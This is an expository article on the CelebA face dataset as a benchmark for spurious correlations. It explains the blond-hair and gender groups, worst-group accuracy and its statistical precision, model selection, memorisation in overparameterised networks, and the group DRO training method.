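# CelebA as a benchmark for spurious correlations: blond hair, gender and group robustness

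## The CelebA dataset and the blond-hair task

CelebA, short for CelebFaces Attributes, is a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as Smiling, Eyeglasses and Blond_Hair. Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong released it in 2015 for work on recognising such attributes in pictures. Since 2019, research groups have also used it as a benchmark to compare methods for keeping image classifiers from relying on spurious correlations. The classifier has to sort people into blond and not blond. Its score is its accuracy on whichever group, defined by hair colour and gender, it classifies worst. This is usually blond men, who make up less than 1% of the images. Classifiers that get about 95% of all images right often get fewer than half of the blond men right, and the usual explanation is that they have learned to use gender as a stand-in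 for hair colour. How well the scores support that explanation depends a good deal on what the pictures show and what "not blond" covers.

### Where the images and labels came from

The photographs in CelebA were collected from the Internet before the labels were added. In *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification*, Sun, Wang and Tang (2014) trained a face-recognition system on CelebFaces+, which had the same number of images as CelebA and the same number of people, 10,177 celebrities. They needed many photographs per person because the usual test set for face recognition had only one photograph of most of the people in it. They did not need a balanced sample of hair colours among men and women for this purpose.

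Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) then turned the collection into an attribute dataset in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*. They were building a system of two linked neural networks, one to find the face in a photograph and one to predict its attributes, and needed far more labelled faces than any public dataset offered. Each image has 40 attribute labels, more than eight million in total, and the positions of five facial points. The paper rounds the size of the dataset to ten thousand people with twenty images each, and MMLAB's dataset page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, gives the exact figures. A copy of the accompanying notes on the data-hosting site DagsHub dates the first version to 28 September 2015 and lists two sets of pictures, the original web photographs and a version with the faces aligned and cropped.

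Liu and colleagues wrote nothing about the labelling except that "a professional labeling company" had done it. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) audited the labels in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* and found no description of the procedure and no estimate of its accuracy. So it is unknown whether the annotators had a definition of "blond", or whether they looked at whole photographs or cropped faces. The definition matters, since two annotators who relabelled 1,000 of the images for Wu and colleagues disagreed about blond hair on 101 of them.

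Liu and colleagues split the images by person, with eight thousand people in the training set, one thousand in a second set and one thousand in the test set. No one appears in more than one set, so a classifier cannot score well on the test by memorising the hair of people in the training images. The official files contain 162,770 training images, 19,867 validation images (for choosing settings such as the length of training) and 19,962 test images, according to *ExMap* (2024).

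Their system reached 95% accuracy on Blond_Hair and 98% on Male, against an average of 87% over all 40 attributes. This made blond hair look like one of the easier labels, although a program that answered "not blond" to every test image would score about 87%. The results table has one figure per attribute, with no breakdown by gender.

### How a classifier learns to call someone blond

An image classifier is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It computes a score *s* from the pixels of a photograph, and a standard formula, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), converts the score into a probability that the person is blond. Training uses the label to calculate a penalty, called the loss, which is −log p if the label is blond and −log(1 − p) if it is not. If the classifier gives a blond woman a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if it gives a blond man a probability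 of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The training program calculates how the loss would change with each weight, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over many small batches of images.

Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), lowers the average loss over all the training images, with each image weighted equally. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training set, according to *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022), so their losses have a weight of 0.85% in the average. The model can lower the loss by using any pattern of pixels that helps to predict the label, whether it is in the hair, the jaw or the lipstick.

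### Spurious correlations, shortcuts and groups

A spurious correlation is a link between an attribute and the label that holds in the training data but does not define the label and may fail elsewhere. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) reports that about 94% of the CelebA images marked blond show women. But being a woman is not part of the definition of blond hair, and the link would be useless for finding blond people in a set of photographs that shows only men.

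The correlation is in the data, while a shortcut is a feature that a trained model uses in place of, or in addition to, the one the task is about. For example, a classifier has a shortcut if it lowers its blond score whenever it detects a beard, whatever the colour of the hair. It may still respond well to hair colour, but the beard can change the result, so that it labels a woman with dark-blond hair as blond and a bearded man with the same hair as not blond. *Learning to Split* describes the expected result of standard training on CelebA in these terms, with "male" becoming a cue for "not blond".

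Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, give the common explanation for why a blond-hair classifier might rely on gender: models pick up attributes that are easy to learn, and the resulting shortcuts can raise overall accuracy. This is plausible for a coloured watermark or a background of water, but less obviously so for gender. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) calls gender arguably the most complex of the misleading features in its datasets, because a model has to weigh many simpler facial features to recognise it. *BiasFlow* (2026) trains simple classifiers to predict gender from the internal features of a blond-hair model, and warns that their success shows only that the information is recoverable, not whether the blond-hair classifier uses it.

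The benchmark therefore evaluates a classifier's behaviour group by group. A group consists of all images that share one label and one attribute value. Hair label and gender give four groups: blond women, blond men, non-blond women and non-blond men. Average accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier gets right, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any of the four groups. The test set has 180 blond men among its 19,962 images, so a classifier that got all of them wrong and every other image right would have an average accuracy of 99.1% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

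A classifier that uses gender as a shortcut would probably have a low worst-group score. But a low score does not by itself prove that the classifier uses this shortcut, because a group can also be hard to classify for other reasons, such as few examples, unclear labels, or hair that is darker or shorter than in the other blond group.

### A demographic case beside the birds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made CelebA into a benchmark for spurious correlations in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019, published in 2020). They were studying group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a training method that minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss instead of the average loss. To test it, they wanted problems in which a known attribute goes with the label most of the time. They kept CelebA's official split, used Blond_Hair as the target and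 Male as the spurious attribute, and trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network.

The researchers created one of the problems, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, appear against an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear against a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird against a forest. Another problem used pairs of sentences in which words like "never" tend to appear when the two sentences contradict each other.

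Sagawa and colleagues were concerned about rare groups partly for reasons of equity. They cited Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 audit of commercial gender classifiers, which examined gender and ethnicity, as a reason to expect models to learn associations between a label and demographic traits. CelebA contains images of people, so a model that works less well for one gender might cause harm that misclassifying a bird on an unusual background would not.

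Sagawa and colleagues also had more control over Waterbirds than over CelebA. They could put as many landbirds on water as on land in the Waterbirds test set by pasting in more birds. They could not produce more photographs of blond men, so blond men are as rare in the CelebA test set as in training. However, the CelebA photographs are real. *SpurLens* (2025) points out that a model may fail on Waterbirds because the pasted images look odd, even if it does not rely on the background.

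The link between gender and blond hair in CelebA was not designed, whereas the link between bird and background in Waterbirds was created deliberately, at a chosen strength. Gender in CelebA also correlates with other attributes, including make-up, hats and baldness. When a classifier fails on blond men, the group labels alone are not enough to identify which of these is responsible.

### Who counts as non-blond

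Sagawa and colleagues named their two classes "blond" and "dark", but "dark" is wrong for a large part of the second class. Blond_Hair is a yes-or-no label, so that class contains every image without the label, whether or not the person has dark hair. CelebA has separate labels for black, brown and grey hair, baldness and hats, so we can put limits on what the class contains. The counts in the table come from Dataset Ninja, a site that publishes dataset statistics, and agree with the percentages that the blogger Yumi computed from the label file. The shares of women come from *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019), which tabulates them for CelebA's attributes.

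| Label | Images | Share showing women |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 29,983 | 94% |
| Brown hair | 41,572 | 69% |
| Black hair | 48,472 | 48% |
| Wearing a hat | 9,817 | 30% |
| Grey hair | 8,499 | 15% |
| Bald | 4,547 | 0% |

Of the 172,616 non-blond images, at most 90,044 (52%) are labelled as having black or brown hair, since some images may have both labels. Adding the labels for grey hair, baldness and hats brings the total to at most 112,907. At least 59,709 non-blond images, more than a third, therefore have none of the five labels. Some of these people may have red hair, for which CelebA has no label, and annotators may have found the colour of others' hair too unclear to mark.

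Almost all images of bald or hat-wearing people are labelled non-blond. *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) counts 14,176 of them in the non-blond class, or 8.2% of that class, and 166 in the blond class. (Its text gives the blond share as 0.05%, but its counts give 0.55%.) "Not blond" is the correct label for a bald man, and a classifier can reach it without using colour. The task differs between the genders because bald, grey-haired and hat-wearing people are mostly men, while brown hair, which shades into blond, is more common among the women. Classifying women largely requires telling one hair colour from another, whereas cues such as "little hair visible" can help in classifying men.

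A classifier that used such a cue, associating little visible hair with "not blond", would tend to miss blond men with short hair, even if it had no representation of gender. *Decompose-and-Compose* reports that short hair seems to correlate with the non-blond label, but this is based only on looking through the images, because CelebA has no label for hair length. An unlabelled property that correlates with both gender and the blond label is a hidden confounder.

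*Density-Aware Translation* (June 2026) still lists the classes as "Dark hair" and "Blonde hair". It tests vision-language models, which match images with text and can classify photographs from a written description of each class without training on CelebA. If the description says "dark hair", a grey-haired man fits neither class. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) removes bald men from the task and uses them as examples of inputs that a hair-colour classifier should flag as out-of-distribution. The standard benchmark includes these men in the non-blond class.

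### Use in 2025 and 2026

The pairing of blond hair and gender remains a default benchmark for new training methods. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) includes CelebA among the "established benchmarks", *HSFM* (2026) calls it "a standard benchmark", and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists it among four widely used benchmarks. *SAGE* (2026) and *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) both use training sets with 1,387 blond men, the same number as Sagawa and colleagues, which makes results easier to compare across years.

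Researchers have also used the test on models other than the networks Sagawa and colleagues designed it for. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) applies it to vision-language models without further training, and treats it as the simpler of two tests because it involves a single spurious attribute. This setting does not use the CelebA training images, so any link the model has between gender and hair colour must come from other data.

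Although CelebA is widely used, some papers describe it inaccurately. According to the figures in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), 24% of the women and 2% of the men in the training set are blond. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) nevertheless states that most of the women are blond, and *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) names blond women as the majority group, although non-blond women outnumber them by about three to one. These errors obscure which shortcut a model could use. Predicting that every man is not blond would be right 98% of the time, while predicting that every woman is blond would be wrong about three times out of four.

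In *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (November 2026), standard training still fails on the task, with 95.60% average accuracy but 47.20% on the worst group. The paper then swaps the two labels, so the classifier predicts gender, and hair colour becomes the potentially spurious attribute. The four groups are unchanged and blond men are just as rare, but standard training now reaches 87.22% on the worst group.

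## The four groups and the worst-group score

The group counts help explain why the label swap changes worst-group accuracy so much. The counts below come from *ExMap*, and *SAGE* gives the same ones for training and validation.

| Group | Training | Share of training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 8,276 | 7,535 |
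| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% | 182 | 180 |
| All images | 162,770 | 100% | 19,867 | 19,962 |

Papers differ on which of these groups to call a minority. *SAGE* marks only blond men. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which introduced a method that trains a network a second time with extra weight on its early mistakes, also lists non-blond women. It includes them because they too go against the correlation, even though they are the largest group in the dataset.

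The training, validation and test sets have similar group proportions, but women make up 58% of the training images and 61% of the test images. That gap is larger than a random split of individual images would produce. Liu and colleagues split the dataset by person, which also affects how precise the worst-group score can be.

### How closely gender and hair colour go together

In the training set, 24.2% of the 94,509 images of women and 2.0% of the 68,261 images of men show blond hair. The odds of blond hair (blond images divided by non-blond ones) are 22,880 / 71,629 = 0.319 for women and 1,387 / 66,874 = 0.0207 for men, which gives an odds ratio of about 15.4.

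The correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no labels looks much less dramatic. It is the difference between the two rates, rescaled by how common women and blond hair are in the whole training set (58.1% and 14.9%):

φ = (0.242 − 0.020) × √(0.581 × 0.419 / (0.149 × 0.851)) ≈ 0.31

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets and measured the correlation between the two labels in most of them, on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (each label determines the other). The correlation was 0.31 for CelebA and 0.87 for Waterbirds.

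The coefficient is low partly because women outnumber blond people by almost four to one. Even if every blond person in the training set were a woman, most women would still not be blond, and the coefficient would reach only 0.36. So the correlation in CelebA is close to the strongest that its mix of genders and hair colours allows.

The link is also lopsided. Women make up 94% of the blond images and 52% of the non-blond ones. Blond hair is therefore a strong predictor of a person's gender, much stronger than being a woman is of hair color.

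### What gender alone predicts

A classifier given only a person's gender would be most accurate if it labeled everyone not blond, because most women in the training images, like most men, are not blond. It would be right for 85.1% of the images, the same score as a classifier that ignored gender and always gave the more common answer. If it instead labeled every woman blond and every man not blond, it would be right for 22,880 blond women and 66,874 non-blond men, or 55.1% of the images.

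Gender becomes a useful predictor of hair color once the two classes count equally. Labeling every woman blond and every man non-blond is correct for 94.3% of the blond images and 48.3% of the non-blond ones, an average of 71.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. *HSFM* trains on a class-balanced version of CelebA that has only 11,841 non-blond men. If its non-blond class has as many images as its blond class, the same rule averages 71.5%.

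In Waterbirds, a classifier that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%, while always answering "landbird" would score 76.8%. On CelebA, by contrast, a network that reaches 95% average accuracy must be using something besides gender, presumably mostly hair.

Gender can help a classifier even when the hair is visible. Suppose the hair in a photograph is *k* times as likely to be seen on a blond person as on a non-blond person, and *k* is the same for both genders. To minimize errors, the classifier should answer "blond" when *k* multiplied by the odds that a person of that gender is blond exceeds 1. This requires *k* to be above 3.1 for a woman and above 48 for a man. Hair with a *k* of 10, perhaps dark blond hair in poor light, should then be classified as blond on a woman and as not blond on a man.

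A weak correlation can hurt blond men badly because the higher threshold for men reduces total errors by avoiding many false alarms among 66,874 non-blond men, while misclassifying more of the 1,387 blond ones. The threshold matters only when the hair is ambiguous. In Waterbirds, the same calculation gives thresholds of 62 on land and 0.17 on water, so a bird on water should be classified as a waterbird even if its appearance favors landbird by up to about six to one. These thresholds are for an ideal classifier, and a trained network may not follow them.

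### Class imbalance, correlation and rarity

The table of counts combines three properties that could each make blond men hard to classify. Class imbalance is the low overall share of blond images (14.9%). The correlation is the difference in that share between women and men. Rarity is the small number of images of blond men available for training.

Yang and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to separate the class imbalance from the correlation. Leaving the hair itself aside, the probability that a man is blond is

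P(blond) × P(man | blond) / P(man) = 0.149 × (0.057 / 0.419) ≈ 0.020

The first factor, 0.149, is the same for both genders and reflects the class imbalance. The ratio in brackets comes from the correlation and is 0.14 for men and 1.62 for women. If gender and hair colour were unrelated, it would be 1 for both.

If hair color and gender were uncorrelated, the training set would contain about 10,180 blond men, or 6.3% of the images, and they would still be the smallest group. The correlation reduces their number by a further factor of seven, to 1,387. That number can also change while the class imbalance and the correlation stay fixed. For example, doubling the number of photographs in the same proportions would give a network 2,774 blond men to learn from. *HSFM* balances the classes but still has only 1,387 blond men, who make up less than 3% of its training images.

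CelebA and Waterbirds combine these properties differently. The first three rows of the table are from Yang and colleagues, and the others follow from the group counts.

| | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between attribute and label | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| Gap between the shares of the two classes | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Gap between the shares of the two attribute values | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Training accuracy from the attribute alone | 85.1% | 95.0% |
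| Training accuracy from always giving the common answer | 85.1% | 76.8% |
| Smallest group in training | 1,387 (0.9%) | 56 (1.2%) |
| Smallest group in test | 180 | 642 |

On these measures, CelebA has the weaker correlation and the stronger class imbalance. Yang and colleagues class it as a case of both. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) instead describes CelebA as a dataset for studying attribute imbalance, in which one attribute value is much rarer than the other. Gender is imbalanced in this way among the blond images, but the gender split over the whole training set is 58 to 42.

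A standard classifier's accuracies show signs of both the imbalance and the correlation. *Just Train Twice* reports 47.2% for blond men, 89.1% for blond women, 95.1% for non-blond women and 99.3% for non-blond men. Within each hair label, accuracy is lower for the gender that goes against the correlation. But accuracy is also lower for blond women, who follow the correlation, than for non-blond women, who go against it. *Just Train Twice* suggests that this is because the blond label is rare. Another reason could be that some brown hair shades into blond.

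The label swap in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* changes only one of the three properties, the class imbalance. Men are 42% of the training images, so a classifier that predicts gender has nearly balanced classes. The better balance may account for much of the rise in worst-group accuracy, but the swap also changes the task, and gender may be easier to see in these photographs than the difference between blond and light brown hair.

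Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, argue that how much a correlation matters depends on how easily a network can learn the attribute and the label, as well as on the group counts. They therefore train the same network twice, once in the standard way and once with each image weighted by the inverse of its group's size. Their statistic *K* is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the worst test group's correct labels under the reweighted network to their probability under the standard one. *K* is 2.39 for CelebA, the highest of their 11 datasets, and 1.32 for Waterbirds.

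Bell and colleagues conclude that the spurious correlation is the main source of CelebA's difficulty. As evidence, *K* rose when they made versions of the dataset with a stronger correlation. However, weighting by group size also removes the class imbalance, and it gives each blond man about 52 times the weight of a non-blond woman. A high *K* shows that these changes together make the network much better on the worst group, but not how much of the improvement comes from breaking the link with gender.

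### How precise the score is

Scoring the worst group separately exposes errors on blond men that the average can hide. However, this score is usually based on just 180 photographs of blond men, so each photograph counts for 0.56 percentage points.

Another 180 photographs of blond men would give a somewhat different result. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent images it is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). Sagawa and colleagues reported 88.9% for group DRO, which is 160 of the 180 images:

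√(0.889 × 0.111 / 180) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 points

The usual 95% range, about two standard errors either way, runs from roughly 84% to 93%. Sagawa and colleagues reported these standard errors beside their scores. Standard training scored 47.8%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The gap between the two methods is far too large to be due to chance, but a two-point lead amounts to fewer than four images.

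Waterbirds gives a more precise worst-group score than CelebA, although its test set is less than a third as large. Its smallest test group has 642 images, so an accuracy of 88.9% has a standard error of 1.2 points. CelebA would need nearly a thousand blond men in its test set to bring the standard error down to one point.

Even a standard error of 2.3 points is probably too low. The formula treats the images as independent, but CelebA has about 20 photographs per person, so some of the 180 are likely to show the same man. A model that gets one picture of him wrong will often get the others wrong too. The number of different men would therefore be a better measure of the amount of evidence than the number of photographs. The standard error also doesn't account for errors in the labels.

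The worst-group score also tends to be too low when a method has brought the groups close together, because it is the lowest of four estimates. A model might have a true accuracy of 90% on both blond men and non-blond women, and higher on the others. Its score falls if the blond men in the test set happen to be hard to classify, but stays near 90% if they happen to be easy, because non-blond women then become the worst group. Over many such test sets, the score would average about 89.1%, almost a point too low.

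A model with high worst-group accuracy can also raise many false alarms. If a model were right on 90% of every group, it would correctly identify 162 blond men in the test set and wrongly call about 750 other men blond. Fewer than one in five of the men it called blond would have the label. For the standard classifier in *Just Train Twice*, which has much lower worst-group accuracy, about three in five do. Among the models Yang and colleagues trained, those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) in the class where precision was worst.

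### Comparing two models

Suppose model A classifies 164 of 180 blond men correctly and model B classifies 160 correctly, a lead of 2.2 percentage points for A. If each model were tested on its own sample of 180 men, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.2 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

But both models classify the same photographs, which allows a more sensitive comparison using only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. For example, A alone might be right on 12 images and B alone on 8. The standard error of the difference is now 2.5 points. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time, so the evidence for A is still very weak.

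The evidence for A is strongest if the models disagree on only four images and A is right on all of them. Four tosses of a fair coin all land on the same side one time in eight, so this would not meet the usual 5% standard either. Meeting it takes at least six disagreements, all in favour of the same model, which is a lead of 3.3 points. No smaller lead on the 180 blond men can be statistically significant in this test. A larger lead may be, but readers can only check with both models' answers for each image.

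The worst-group score also varies between training runs of the same method, because the images arrive in a different order and some of the weights start at different random values. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, trained each of seven methods five times with its best settings. On CelebA, the standard deviation of the score across runs ranged from 1.1 points for group DRO to 7.7 for the method from *Just Train Twice*. They found no significant difference on CelebA among the four methods that train without gender labels, although their average scores differed by up to seven points.

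More runs give a better estimate of a method's average score on these 180 men, but they do not show how it would do on other men. *ExMap*, for example, reports a standard deviation of 0.5 points over five runs of its method on CelebA. That is less than the score changes when one test image is classified differently, but it does not include the uncertainty from having only 180 photographs.

The number after a score also means different things in different papers. Sagawa and colleagues report the sampling error of the test images, and Idrissi and colleagues report the standard deviation between runs. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) reports a 95% confidence interval for the mean of five runs, calculated as 1.96 standard deviations divided by √5, so a standard deviation of 2.3 points would appear as ±2.0.

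The benchmark is still useful for telling methods apart. Bell and colleagues compared 22 methods and found that their worst-group scores had a standard deviation of 13.9 points on CelebA, against 5.3 on Waterbirds. Differences of that size are easy to see with 180 images, but it is difficult to rank methods that all score in the high eighties.

### Choosing a model on 182 validation images

Researchers train networks with different settings, such as the size of each weight update, and save versions at different stages of training. They usually choose the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, then test it. The validation set has 182 blond men, so this choice is about as noisy as the final score.

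Yang and colleagues tried 16 random settings for each method, and Idrissi and colleagues tried 50. If 16 models all had a true accuracy of 88.9% and made independent errors, the highest score on 182 validation images would be about four points too high. With 50 models, it would be about five points too high. In practice the effect is smaller, because models tend to fail on the same images. Choosing the highest validation score doesn't inflate the test score, because the test set shows different people. But the chosen model may be worse than another that happened to score lower on the validation images.

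How much this matters depends on how much the candidates differ. *Just Train Twice* repeated its selection with a twentieth of the validation set, 993 images, which would include about nine blond men. Each of those nine images would change the group's accuracy by about 11 points, yet the test score was 82.2%, slightly above the 81.1% with the full set. (The caption of the results table says that performance fell on CelebA, but the numbers show that it fell on Waterbirds.) The search covered only a few settings, and some were probably so much better than others that nine images were enough to tell them apart.

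Some methods also train on validation images, which leaves even fewer for choosing settings. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) tests its method by dividing a validation set into three parts, training on two and choosing settings on the third. With CelebA's validation set, the third part would contain about 61 blond men. The paper separately reports results with settings chosen on the test set, and treats them as the best its method could achieve.

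Choosing by average accuracy avoids the small sample, but it can favor versions that do poorly on the worst group. When the settings of the method in *Just Train Twice* were chosen this way, its worst-group accuracy on the test set fell from 81.1% to 40.6%. Yang and colleagues compared several criteria that need no gender labels with an ideal choice, the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on the test set. On CelebA, choosing by average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 18.6 points below the ideal. Choosing by accuracy on the worse of the two classes, blond and non-blond, reduced the gap to 5.0 points, compared with 0.8 on Waterbirds. Part of the CelebA gap may be due to chance, because the ideal version is chosen and scored on the same 180 test images.

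The range of settings that researchers try can matter more than any of these errors. Standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 47.2% in *Just Train Twice* and 79.7% in the study by Idrissi and colleagues. Both used the same kind of network and selected the model by worst-group validation accuracy. *Just Train Twice* tried three combinations of learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It did not try the combination that worked best for Idrissi and colleagues, a learning rate of 0.0001 with a weight decay of 0.1.

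## Why standard training fails on blond men and how group DRO corrects it

Sagawa and colleagues used fairly ordinary settings when they first measured how standard training treats blond men. They trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on other photographs, on CelebA for 50 epochs (passes through the training images), with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a very small penalty on large weights. The network classified 94.8% of the test images correctly, but only 41.1% of the images of blond men (74 of 180), the worst group.

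This failure did not show in the training accuracies. The network correctly classified 99.9% of its worst training group, which for blond men would mean one or two errors in 1,387 photographs. Accuracy on the worst group fell by 59 points between training and test, compared with about 5 points over all images.

### How a network memorises blond men

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, informally call this behaviour "memorizing". The network fits every training image of a small group, but through patterns that do not carry over to new images of the same group. CelebA contains many such patterns. For example, a network could learn to label a particular man blond from his face or a backdrop that recurs in his pictures, which does not help on the test set because it contains different people.

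Once a network has memorised an image, that image has almost no further effect on training. For an image labelled blond, the slope of the loss with respect to the score *s* is *p* − 1, where *p* is the predicted probability of blond. The slope is −0.9 when *p* is 0.1, but only −0.001 when *p* is 0.999. Once the network can classify a blond man's photo by recognising his face, further training on that photo does little to make it use his hair.

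*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple artificial problem to analyse how memorisation keeps a model relying on a spurious feature. Each example has a core feature that follows the label, a spurious feature that agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples, and its own random noise. The spurious feature has a larger scale, so the model learns it first. The model can then memorise each of the remaining 10% by its noise, and it keeps relying on the spurious feature. Without the noise, it can fit those examples only by using the core feature, and it classifies new examples well. The paper proves a version of this for linear models trained on very large datasets.

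Larger networks can memorise more of their training data. In their 2020 follow-up, Sagawa and colleagues trained a smaller relative of ResNet-50 on CelebA at widths from 1 to 96, giving each group the same total weight. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. The wide networks made no training errors, but their error on the worst test group rose above 60%, even though their average accuracy improved.

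They argue that training favours solutions with small weights, and that each memorised example requires some extra weight. A model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise only the examples that go against the correlation, while one that relies on a noisy core feature has to memorise some examples from every group. If the exceptions are rare enough, relying on the spurious feature requires smaller weights.

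This account does not fit CelebA well. The theorem in the 2020 paper assumes that fewer than one example in 2,000 contradicts the correlation. In CelebA, the rule "women are blond and men are not" is wrong for 45% of the training images, so a network relying on gender alone would have to memorise far too many of them. The account is more plausible for a network that uses hair colour in clear cases and gender in doubtful ones, because it would mainly have to memorise the blond men whose hair is hard to judge.

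Some evidence of memorisation also comes from inside trained networks. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for channels (small pattern detectors in a network) with unusually large weights or a strong influence on the loss. Setting one to three of these channels to zero changed CelebA training accuracy by 9 to 10 points for blond men, and by at most 5.3 points for any other group. This fits the idea that a few channels store the training images of blond men, but any disturbance would also strongly affect accuracy in a group with many borderline cases. On Waterbirds, they also measured test accuracy, which mostly changed less than training accuracy for the small groups, as expected if the network had memorised training images. *FairDropout* (2025) likewise found that it took fewer neurons to flip the prediction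 for an image from a minority group than for one from a majority group.

You et al. then trained networks to depend less on such channels. This raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 47.0% to 57.8%, but about four in ten images in the worst group were still misclassified.

### The group DRO objective

Instead of one average over all training images, group DRO averages the loss within each group *g*, which has *n*_g images. It then looks for the network weights θ that minimise the largest of these averages:

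minimise over θ: max over *g* of (1/*n*_g) × (sum of the losses on the images in *g*)

Under group DRO, the size of a group no longer affects its importance. If blond men have the highest average loss, the only way to improve the objective is to lower that loss.

"Distributionally robust" here means robust to changes in the mix of groups after training. A classifier's average loss on any mix of the four groups is a weighted average of the four group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A classifier with a low worst-group loss would therefore do reasonably well even on photographs of only blond men, as long as they resembled the blond men in CelebA.

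Earlier papers had proposed this objective for other kinds of distribution shift. Sagawa and colleagues applied it to large networks that can fit all their training data, and developed a new algorithm to optimize it. Training requires the Male label to sort images into groups, but the label is not an input to the network, so the classifier can run on photographs without gender labels.

### One update, step by step

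The maximum is awkward to minimise directly, because the worst group can change from one moment to the next. The algorithm therefore keeps a weight *q* for each group. The four weights add up to 1, and they rise for groups with high losses. In its basic form, each round has four steps:

1. Pick one of the groups at random, each with the same probability, and pick a training image from it.
2. Calculate the loss on that image and multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss). The step size η controls how fast the group weights react.
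3. Divide all the group weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss on the image, with a step proportional to the group's new weight.

In practice, the program processes images in batches. The table shows one update for a batch that contains all four groups. The losses are invented, the group weights start equal, and η is 0.1.

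| Group | Invented loss | Old weight | exp(0.1 × loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 2.0 | 0.250 | 1.221 | 0.283 |
| Blond women | 0.5 | 0.250 | 1.051 | 0.244 |
| Non-blond women | 0.3 | 0.250 | 1.030 | 0.239 |
| Non-blond men | 0.1 | 0.250 | 1.010 | 0.234 |

For blond men, step 2 gives 0.250 × 1.221 = 0.305. The four products add up to 1.078, and 0.305 / 1.078 = 0.283. The network then takes a step that lowers the weighted loss

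0.283 × 2.0 + 0.244 × 0.5 + 0.239 × 0.3 + 0.234 × 0.1 ≈ 0.78

Blond men contribute 72% of this total. With the same losses, they would contribute only 6.5% of the average that standard training minimises. Most of the difference comes from starting with equal group weights, which alone would give blond men 69% of the total. The updates add more over time. If the losses stayed the same for 20 rounds, the weight of blond men would reach 90%. Normally their loss falls as the network learns, and the other groups then regain some weight.

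An older algorithm for group DRO picked the group with the worst average loss in each round, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They proved that the error of their own algorithm shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* after *T* rounds if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys). Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the evidence that the algorithm works on CelebA is experimental. Training with it takes less than 5% longer than standard training.

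The group weights can still become unstable or too concentrated. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which adapts the method to language models, notes that losses from small batches are noisy and can make the weights swing back and forth. A batch of 128 images drawn evenly from the four CelebA groups has about 32 blond men, but a random batch from the whole training set has about one. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) describes a different failure on small datasets, where a large step size puts nearly all the weight on one hard group. It adds a penalty that pulls the weights back towards equality.

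### Why group DRO alone also scored 41.1%

With the same settings, group DRO and standard training both reached 41.1% test accuracy on CelebA's worst group. Group DRO fitted every group perfectly in training and averaged 94.7% on the test set.

Losses cannot be negative, so if the average loss is close to zero, the loss of every sizeable group is too. A network that has memorised the training set is therefore already near the best possible value of both objectives. In step 2 the algorithm multiplies each group weight by a number close to exp(0) = 1, and in step 4 the slope of the loss is close to zero, so even a large group weight hardly changes the network. In slides about the paper, Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO "only controls training error", while the errors on blond men appear in the test.

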